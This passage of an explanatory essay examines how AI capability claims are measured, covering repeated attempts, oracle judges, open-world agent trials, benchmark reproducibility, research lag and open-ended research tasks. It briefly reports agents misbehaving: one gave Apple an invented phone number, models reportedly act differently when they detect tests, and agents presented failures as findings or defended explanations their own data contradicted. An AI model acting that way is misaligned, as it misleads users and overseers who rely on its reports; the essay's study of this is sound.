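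An imperfect checker removes much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right (p = 0.2), it has an 18% chance of being right and accepted and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted. After up to ten attempts, the user gets a right answer about 66% of the time, compared with 89% for a perfect checker. More attempts hardly help, because about 31% of accepted answers are wrong no matter how many attempts the user allows.

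The formula also requires the success rate on the task in question, not the average over many tasks. If a model averages 20% because it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts at each task will still solve 20% of the tasks, not the 89% the formula predicts.

McFadyen and colleagues counted any correct submission as a success, so the gains they found from further submissions reflect how often a model is right at least once. In half of the runs, the model was also told after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it, and most users can't supply such feedback. For the runs without feedback, the researchers also tried grading only the first or last answer. This lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then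 replaced it with a worse one.

### The best answer from 21 models

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, count the best answer over many models as well as many attempts. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. They then calculated the score of an all-knowing judge who picks a right answer to each question whenever there is one. The judge made 82% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark.

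The subtitle is misleading, and so is the conference abstract of *The Capability Frontier*, which calls the reduction in errors an "accuracy improvement". The average score rose from 82.4% to 95.2%, or 12.8 points. The 82% figure is somewhat high even as a reduction in errors, since the average error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, or by 73%. The 82% comes from calculating the reduction on each benchmark separately and then averaging, so going from 97.4% to 100% on a set of Python exercises counts as a 100% reduction in errors.

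An all-knowing judge also counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, so with this judge a model that knew nothing would score 94%. On the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, the judge scored 100% with one attempt from each of the 21 real models. Those models know a great deal, but one random guess from each would have given almost the same score, 99.8%.

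The programming results are more informative because random text almost never passes a test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the judge raised the score from 40.8% to 74.2%, so other models or repeated attempts solved many tasks that the best model usually failed. A firm with good tests could get some of that gain, but the average cost across the 16 benchmarks rose about 55-fold, from $0.169 to $9.335. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a free and perfect judge, and they expect the cost to be lower with a more efficient method, such as stopping at the first right answer.

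They also calculated the score for a selector that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right, without seeing any answers. This cut errors by 54%, for an average score of 88.8%. They corrected for chance, since the model that looks best after ten runs may only have been lucky. The result is a fairer measure of how much the models' strengths differ, but a buyer would still need to know in advance which model suits each question.

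### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks both overstate and understate ability. They overstate it because developers can train for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically, and because benchmarks leave out the complications of real work. They understate it because testers can't afford to spend much on each of several hundred tasks. An agent may also fail because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

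Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to supplement benchmarks with open-world evaluations, which give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and researchers read the record of what it did instead of relying on a score. Kapoor and colleagues cite, for example, an experiment costing about $20,000 in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

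For their own first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in how the agent handled the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest to checking whether Apple had replied.

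People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The record also showed that the agent gave Apple an invented phone number, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. A benchmark based only on whether Apple published the app would have missed both problems.

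Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the test, reasoning that publishing the app would demonstrate the ability whether or not the agent had been told.

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that managed the task one time in ten would have a 10% chance of succeeding in a single trial. Such trials are also hard to reproduce, and they can't be used to rank models because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. The task might also be easier a year later, since an agent could find an account of the first trial online.

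Human help also makes it harder to judge how much of the result to credit to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the crash on the software around the agent, but they call this a judgement call, and a firm using the same software would have had to deal with the crash too. The trial is good evidence that an agent could publish a simple app with a little help, but much weaker evidence that a firm could leave an agent to do the job alone, especially as Apple raised no substantive objections and the agent never had to respond to a rejection.

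## Research methods in a young and fast-changing field

The App Store trial involved one agent, one app and one attempt, and the researchers presented it as a first try. According to the methods account, much of what people believe about frontier models rests on equally little evidence but is treated as established knowledge. Physicists accept that water boils at 100°C at sea level because many people measured it with different thermometers, which exposed mistakes. A typical finding about a frontier model comes from one group that ran a few models through its own test, and although the finding may well be true, nobody else has checked it for mistakes.

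This weakness affects averages, comparisons and general statements, such as "this training method improves reasoning" or "AI can't diagnose patients". It hardly affects some other results, such as a computer-checked proof, which doesn't need a second laboratory to confirm it.

### Exploration presented as confirmation

Exploratory research looks for ideas worth testing, while confirmatory research tests an idea stated beforehand. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Herrmann and others, who argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory, although researchers write them up as confirmatory. Researchers usually run these experiments to show that a new method is an improvement, and they seldom report what result would have counted against it.

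Suppose ten groups each invent a training method that does nothing. Each group tests a model once before training and once after, on an exam of 30 questions. The model's score varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points. Each group has about an 11% chance of seeing a gain of three questions or more, so the chance that at least one group does is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69%. If one does, it publishes a ten-point improvement and the others move on. Nobody has cheated, but readers don't see the nine failures, and the gain will probably vanish when someone repeats the experiment.

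A weak comparison can produce a false gain even when luck plays no part. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined papers that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, to improve mathematical reasoning. They found possible discrepancies between the scores those papers gave for the starting models and the scores from official releases and standardised tests. One such model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gets about 64% on the MATH500 benchmark, according to several groups they cite. If a paper tested it with poor settings and got 50%, a trained model at 65% would seem to have gained 15 points, though better settings alone would have supplied 14 of them. The training may have taught the model little more than the format of the test. The papers gave too little evidence that their methods work, although the methods may still be effective.

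### Thirty questions and a random seed

The 4.8 points in the example come from a real model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small, freely available models on three sets of mathematics problems. One set was the 2024 AIME exam, which has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

Changing only the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choice of words, moved scores on the exam by up to 15 points over 20 runs. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, which limits the model to its more likely next words, moved them by up to 8.

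Scores could also depend on the hardware and the testing software. The same model with the same settings scored up to 8 points differently across five computer clusters, even though the researchers had averaged over several seeds. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word the model writes and may then change everything after it. Switching the testing software lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% and left another's unchanged at 26.6%.

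Variation of this size can reverse a ranking. Over ten seeds, a model called DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% on the exam, and the model its developers started from averaged 28.7%. But both scores vary enough that if a tester ran each model once, the starting model would match or beat DeepScaleR about one time in five. Averaging over ten runs cuts the standard deviation of the starting model's score from 4.8 points to about 1.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests for this reason. More runs don't add questions to the exam, though, so the average may still be a poor guide to how the model would do on other questions.

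Many published comparisons also mix scores from different procedures, because the field has no settled standard. Among the papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues examined, one group averaged 64 runs with a limit of 32,768 tokens, while another used a single run with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Differences between their scores may come from these settings rather than from the models. The review of 445 benchmarks found that few papers report this kind of uncertainty.

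### Gains that did and didn't survive a second test

Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result holds. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a range of published models under one procedure, averaging ten runs on each of two editions of the AIME exam. Four of them show how differently such a check can turn out:

| Model | 2024 exam: before and after training | 2025 exam: before and after training |
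|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| LIMR | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| OpenThinker | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% |

Open-RS1's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for their family of models on several tests, but Open-RS1 showed almost no gain on this exam. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both editions. LIMR's ten-point gain held up over ten runs but disappeared on the next year's exam, so the model had apparently learned something specific to the older questions or others like them. OpenThinker's developers used a different method, training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and its gains were large in both years.

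Hochlehnert and colleagues also checked two general findings that others had reported about reasoning models. They confirmed that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, but found that reasoning training did not consistently make a model's answers less varied.

Their own main conclusion is easy to apply too broadly. They found that most of the reinforcement-learning methods they tested gave small or unreliable gains, but nearly all of these methods came from open projects working with small models before mid-2025. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a large company can achieve with the same approach and far more computing power. Prabhu worked on both this study and the one about starting scores, so the two aren't fully independent checks.

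### Closed models and companies' own results

These retests were possible because anyone could download the models. Most frontier models are closed, so outsiders can only send questions to the company's computers. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, don't let users set the random seed. Even when a provider accepts a seed, changes to its computers can change the answers.

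A second group that gets a different result from a closed model may be unable to tell whether the original study was wrong or the model has changed. Once the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the study. A mistaken finding then stays in the literature, and people keep citing it as a fact about AI. Some papers make replication even harder by identifying the model only as "ChatGPT", which has referred to many different models since 2022.

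The company may also be the only source for a result. It chooses which tests to publish, which settings to use and which rivals to compare itself with, and even if each choice is defensible, together they can make the product look better than it is. Suppose a company tries five equally good settings on the 30-question exam and publishes the best score. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the best of five runs will on average be 5.6 points above the model's true average. The company did obtain that score, but a customer who takes it as typical will expect too much of the model.

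*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and finds recurring complaints about commercial pressure, poor documentation and the gaming of results. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an ARC-AGI benchmark. Because the review deliberately collected criticism, it shows what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are.

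### How far published tests lag behind the frontier

Even a careful finding about one model can mislead if people apply it to later models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often academic papers invite this mistake. They searched a research database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 containing words such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and education.

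To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The numbers mean nothing by themselves, but the differences between them do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, for example, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. For each paper,

gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

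The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which the researchers could calculate it. That is about 1.3 times the difference between those two Claude models, and nearly a full generation by the study's measure. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. It was smallest for papers on scientific reasoning (a median of 3.09) and largest for those on education (12.63). In early 2026, the best model in 185 papers was still GPT-3.5 or older, though most of these papers gave the model only as "ChatGPT" and the researchers had to assume the version.

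The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. For the 746 papers that stated their test date and had a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

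The smaller figures may be nearer the truth, because the 180 days approximate the usual time from submitting a paper to publishing it, and researchers run their tests before they submit. Assuming too late a test date means comparing the paper with models that didn't exist when its tests took place. But researchers who report their test dates may also take more care to use current models, in which case 3.52 would be too low for the rest.

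An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class instead of the models tested, and the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini on medical cases, without tools or reasoning, and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads this cannot tell that the evidence concerned one small model. The full papers often omit such details too. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether it was on.

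None of this shows that the conclusions are wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor themselves warn, and they didn't rerun any of the studies with newer models. They had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would have larger gaps than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. Even so, a gap of the same size weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones. If GPT-4 could do a task in 2024, a much stronger successor probably can too, whereas GPT-4's failure at a task is little evidence that the successor would fail.

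The audit has its own weaknesses. Its keyword search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the topics the researchers checked. One language model did most of the reading, although two people checked a sample of its work. An overall index can also underrate a specialised model that is very good in one field.

### The case for standards

In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, called for a science of evaluations. It argued that companies and governments would soon base safety decisions on tests whose results could change with the wording of a prompt. A company that loses money because it can't release a model may challenge the evidence in court, so the evidence has to hold up there. Apollo compared the field with early aviation, before engineers and governments had agreed on how to test an aircraft.

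Others have since proposed specific rules. Hochlehnert and colleagues want researchers to tune the settings separately for each model, report how much results vary across repeated runs, and publish their code and the models' answers. *Frontier Lag* includes a 13-item checklist. Its three most important items are the exact version of the model, the range of AI systems the conclusion is meant to cover, and whether reasoning was on, which together would take about two sentences in a paper. Gringras and Salahshoor also want funders to pay for access to frontier models, since researchers may be using old ones because they are cheap.

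Similar problems appear when scientists use machine learning to study other subjects. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* treats failures to reproduce results there as expected until better practices take hold. If that is also true of research on AI systems, the failures should become rarer as the field matures. But the field may have trouble maturing because AI systems change every few months. A standard written for chatbots in 2023, for example, would not have covered reasoning modes or tools.

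### The case against mechanical rules

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that research needs checking but objects to using signs of good practice as criteria for judging it. Her immediate concern is software that reviews scientific papers. She thinks such software can reasonably look for plagiarism, fake citations or results that the paper's own code doesn't reproduce. She considers it much riskier to let the software rank papers by whether their findings replicate, whether the researchers registered their plans in advance, or whether the result survives many changes to the analysis.

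She argues that replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding to be true. A real improvement can fail to replicate because the test is small or noisy, and a false one can replicate every time if the answers leaked into the training data. The retests of mathematical models support her argument. DeepScaleR's gain is real, but a single repeat would fail to show it about one time in five. LIMR's gain appears in the average of ten runs, but it is not evidence of better reasoning in general.

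Preregistration, or publishing the planned analysis before seeing the data, would have stopped some of the ten imaginary groups from presenting a lucky run as a confirmed prediction. But Hullman points out that researchers can draw valid conclusions from data they have already explored if their statistics account for that exploration. Strictly requiring preregistration would also penalise work with no hypothesis to register, such as building a benchmark, studying a model's mistakes or running an open-world evaluation.

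*Frontier Lag* shows both the value and the limits of registering predictions in advance. Gringras and Salahshoor had registered the prediction about negative conclusions, so they had to report that it failed. They had also registered a test of whether papers use a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family is available. That test included only papers for which a stronger model existed, so, as they acknowledge, the gap could not have been zero or negative. The size of the gap was also sensitive to small changes. The median fell from 12.63 points to 8.54 when they moved GPT-4's release date by one day, because the rules covered only models released within 90 days of each other.

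Hullman also doubts that a result is credible if it survives most of the reasonable ways of analysing the data. Someone has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and those analyses are not a random sample, so a result that holds in 80% of them doesn't have an 80% chance of being true. Requiring results to hold across most analyses might also have discouraged early work on language models, because the models' gains depended heavily on how researchers tested them.

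She would instead require anyone who proposes a check to say what it is evidence of, what decision it should inform and how it could mislead. In one example, which uses a statistical model of psychology studies, learning that a result had replicated helped in judging how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but not in judging whether the original study had the direction of the effect right. Her requirement is more demanding than a checklist, and busy reviewers may not manage it. It doesn't rule out most of the reformers' proposals, since reporting the model's version or running a test ten times gives readers information and leaves them to judge whether the paper is any good.

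### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

Another difficulty with blaming failed claims on poor methods is that AI made enormous progress using such methods. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this point in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announcing his book on the subject. He grants nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks, but calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test questions secret, whereas researchers put them online and spent years competing for better scores on them. According to the textbooks, this should have produced models that were good only at the test.

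Freiesleben and Zezulka describe what Hardt calls the field's "iron rule", under which researchers justify a new method mainly by beating the best previous score. Under the same rule, poor scores can end work on an approach. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a US defence agency's speech benchmark showed in 1987 that the leading AI systems couldn't beat simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long decline in funding.

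Hardt's explanation is that the competition needed only reliable rankings, and rankings held up when researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures. In a more extreme test, researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset as different as possible from ImageNet except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

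This is a good defence of using benchmarks to choose between methods, but it doesn't support most capability claims, because those depend on success rates, which Hardt says don't carry over.

He also thinks that language models have weakened the rankings. In the ImageNet period, competitors trained on the same data. Now each company uses its own, so a worse model may rank higher because it has had more practice on similar questions. Rankings that combine many tasks have a further problem, which is that adding new models can reverse the order of two existing ones, even if neither has changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the ranking uses each model's average position. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join. They come last on the first two tasks, but finish between B and A on the third, where A is poor. A's positions are now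 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead.

Some obvious ways to repair benchmarks don't work well. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on the work of Hardt's group, reports a proof that progress on a benchmark can stall after a few rounds of adding questions that current models get wrong. According to Hardt, models that mark each other's answers tend to favour their own, and when the model being marked is at least as good as the marker, even the best statistical correction is worth no more than doubling the number of answers that people mark.

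Testers may be able to correct for unequal practice by training every model on the same practice questions before the test, so that none has an advantage from having seen more of them. This gives a fairer comparison of what the models can learn to do, but customers will use the models without that extra training. Testers also need permission to train the models, which companies often don't give for their best ones.

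## Skill at checkable science questions and skill at research

Rewarding a model for right answers takes little effort when a program can recognise them, as it often can in mathematics and coding, and much more when an expert has to read each one. Testers face the same constraint when they grade benchmarks, though on a much smaller scale than developers do in training. Training and testing therefore both concentrate on tasks with checkable answers and neglect work such as deciding which question deserves a year's effort, so a claim that a model can do research goes beyond the tasks it was trained and tested on.

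Suppose 30% of a laboratory's work has checkable answers, and a model does 90% of that work well but only 20% of the rest. The model scores 90% on a benchmark of checkable tasks but does 41% of the laboratory's work well (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2). If more training on checkable problems raises its success rate on them from 90% to 98% and changes nothing else, its benchmark score rises by 8 percentage points, while the share of laboratory work it does well rises by 2.4 percentage points.

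The laboratory can't correct the forecast by reweighting the results, because the benchmark has no open-ended tasks. The 20% is invented, and the score doesn't rule out 80%. Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over, and developers also train models on human judgements. The lack of checkable answers is still a reason to expect models to be weaker at open-ended research, but it also makes it hard to tell whether they are.

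Expert opinion is a poor substitute for an answer key because experts often disagree. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. At first their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion and the removal of less confident ratings raised this to 68%. Anthropic separately estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. Its model Fable 5 agreed with 60% of the labels, but with only 92 pairs of proposals the standard error is about five points, so that score is barely distinguishable from chance.

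### Forecasting what scientists will publish

Testers can grade answers to some open questions by waiting until the results are known. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, drawn from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, popular AI papers and benchmark leaderboards. They split each abstract into a problem, an approach and a result, and removed new names that would give the answer away. They then turned these parts into 17,429 questions of four types, using an AI critic to filter out faulty ones.

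They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3. On advances that came after each model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end), the results were:

| Question | Guessing | Range over six models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will work? | 25% | 43.4% to 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Will this result appear by a given date? | 50% | 45.3% to 52.6% | 49.1% |
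| How could someone solve this problem? (marks out of 10) | – | 3.26 to 5.04 | 5.04 |
| When will this result appear? (average error) | – | 4.9 to 35.9 months too late | 9.5 months too late |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models reason well about science but forecast it badly. However, their study has no separate test of reasoning. The good scores come from multiple-choice questions that also require forecasting, so the study compares how well models forecast when the correct answer is listed among the options and when it is not shown.

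The yes-or-no questions are also a doubtful test of forecasting. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, when the results were already public, so its score on later advances is weak evidence about its forecasting ability in particular.

The questions are hard partly because the false items are altered versions of real findings. GPT-5.4 was asked whether anyone would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug makes opioids relieve pain better in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no, reasoning that such a narrow result was unlikely to appear in time. It answered yes to an altered version of the finding, and both answers were wrong. The scores already allow for a general leaning towards yes or no, so caution alone can't explain the models' failure to tell real findings from altered ones.

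On questions about 100 advances in AI, people who saw the same background evidence as GPT-4o got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right, against its 52.5%, and 67.0% of the multiple-choice questions, against its 40.0%. This suggests that at least some of the questions were answerable from the evidence. But GPT-4o had the earliest cutoff of the six models, and the people took part after many of the advances had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but they may still have half remembered some of the advances they were asked about.

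The low marks for proposed solutions are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 got only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the approach that scientists used, while the six models got between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility. A proposal that would have worked but that nobody tried loses marks for matching. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both studies measure how well a model predicts what scientists do, which matters for planning research budgets but is different from having good ideas.

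### Correct answers with wrong explanations

Scientists also have to explain their results, and a grader that checks only the result will miss a bad explanation. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave AI agents a simulation of a light sensor buried in ice. Two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, produce flashes as they pass. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the photons (particles of light) could distinguish muons from electrons, and report what they found. The study had 28 runs, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models.

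One measure known to work for telling muons from electrons is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. It is higher for muons, whose light starts with a sharp burst. None of the five Opus agents given an open-ended prompt chose this measure. Three computed a similar one, the share of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of the time between the first photon and the last. With the sensor 10 metres from the particle's path, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents attributed the difference to electrons producing the sharper burst.

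That explanation is backwards. Electrons produced about 114 photons per event at 10 metres and muons about 14, and an event with more photons is more likely to include a very late one. The agents' measure judged promptness relative to each event's full time range, so a few late photons stretched the electrons' range and made the rest look prompt. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data give 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, where both particles leave only about four photons, the agents' measure gave 0.51 for each and no longer separated them.

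Eulig counts seven such cases in the 28 runs. In another of the seven, the prompt contained a false hint about electrons, which the agent rejected on the evidence. It then chose the spread of arrival times as its measure and said that geometry gives muons a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. The measure works at 20 and 25 metres, but at 10 metres the agent's own table gave muons a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds, barely more than for electrons. In effect, the agent applied a result from some distances to all of them, as people do when they apply a benchmark score beyond the settings tested.

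Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what happens in a setting the agent didn't use as evidence, then comparing the prediction with data from that setting, running one more simulation if necessary. For example, if muons always have the wider spread, they should have it at 10 metres. This check caught four of the seven cases. The other three needed a second check, recomputing the measure known to work, which is only possible when someone already knows the answer. Eulig designed both checks after identifying the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how often the checks would catch new ones. A wrong explanation can also pass.

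One person classified the runs, which all came from one simulation, and no prompt had more than five runs per model. The runs show that agents can reach a result that looks right and defend it with an explanation their own data contradict, but not how often this happens. The models are also no longer current. When the prompt gave the right measure and the reason for it, all five Opus agents applied it correctly.

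### A proof with a certificate

AI proofs are the best evidence of what models can do when checking is reliable. In October OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, a famous open question in theoretical computer science. The conjecture is, roughly, that when many constraints must be satisfied at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). The proof has a version in Lean, so a computer could confirm it was correct before people understood it. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the newly released proofs.

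Aaronson quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found a completely new construction in the model's paper, but thought it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got round known impossibility results. The model did very well on the part that Lean checks, but poorly on explanation and citation, which only a reader can judge.

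We would expect this if training favours whatever a program can grade, though OpenAI may not have put much effort into the writing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and exposition in future releases. Correctness is also less certain for results that have no Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of these results "could have issues".

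The proof was not routine, even though a computer could check it. Lean can confirm a finished argument but can't show which construction to try, so the search was open-ended despite the fixed goal. That goal, however, came from people. Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture, and other researchers had worked out why it mattered. In much of science, most of the work is finding a question that precise.

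### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models decide what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, a skill closer to everyday research. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, and kept them secret. The model under test described experiments in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Every model also had the same research problem, data, scoring, single H100 chip and 40-hour limit on chip time.

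They recruited 24 experts and had at least two attempt each task, through the same coding agent and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. To compare a model with it, Jaffe and Sherburn took the final score of whichever did worse and calculated

multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach that score / chip hours the model needed

If the expert's final score took all 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. (It refused one of the tasks, so the figure rests on seven.)

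How fast models are improving at these research tasks depends on the measure. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, which don't account for speed, have doubled only every 14.6 months. A claim that AI research skill doubles every three months would be true of efficiency on these tasks but not of the quality of the results.

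Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 submissions, and none contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. This was true of the experts' submissions as well as the models'. Good solutions to these tasks may not require invention, or 40 hours may be too short for it. Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment, so it risked mistaking random variation for improvement, a weakness that matters for research generally. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

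Jaffe and Sherburn say their result may overstate what models can do in real research, partly because all the tasks come with a quick, reliable score. To see how much the score helps, they made versions of four tasks whose instructions mentioned a hidden score but didn't explain how to calculate it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

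### Whether the gap is real, and whether it is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and so leave out open-ended tasks.

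Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' versions as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

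The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and proposed hypotheses much like the researchers' own. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that a few unsuccessful signals did not show that no useful signal existed. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

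These agents ran on Opus 4.8, which Jaffe and Sherburn also tested. On their tasks its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it may have been as good as the experts. The same model could therefore choose experiments at about an expert's level when it had a score to improve, but failed badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. This contrast is the best evidence that the gap is one of ability. However, the evidence of failure comes from only two papers, and the graders, who had spent months on approaches of their own, knew that an AI had written them. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that the scaffold caused the failures.

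The word "growing" has less support, because Kirgis and colleagues tested models from a single period, so their results can't show a trend. Jaffe and Sherburn's task versions without a visible score offer a rough check. On those four tasks, the multiplier rose eightfold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0 when the score was visible and about ninefold when it was hidden, so the newer model had gained as much without seeing the score. The tasks still had a score, though, and both models built their own tests in almost every run, which could have let them guess at it.

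The gap might also close if models became reliable judges of research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, each agent had an AI reviewer that never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. If such reviewers can tell good papers from bad, developers could train models to satisfy them, and open-ended research would become partly checkable. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

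Neither group has made the comparisons needed to tell weaker ability from weaker measurement. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts could see the score, so Opus 5.0's 0.54 compares a model that couldn't see it with people who could. If hiding the score also halved the experts' efficiency, the model would be about level with them again, and the drop would only show that research is harder without a score. Kirgis and colleagues could ask their graders to mark a mixture of human and AI papers on the same question without telling them which were which. If the graders rejected most of the human papers too, the two rejections would be weaker evidence about AI's research ability.

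## Models tested alone and models used by people

In most of the experiments described so far, the model worked alone. People who use a model may get less out of it than its score suggests, because they leave out facts, ignore good advice, accept bad advice and spend time checking its answers.

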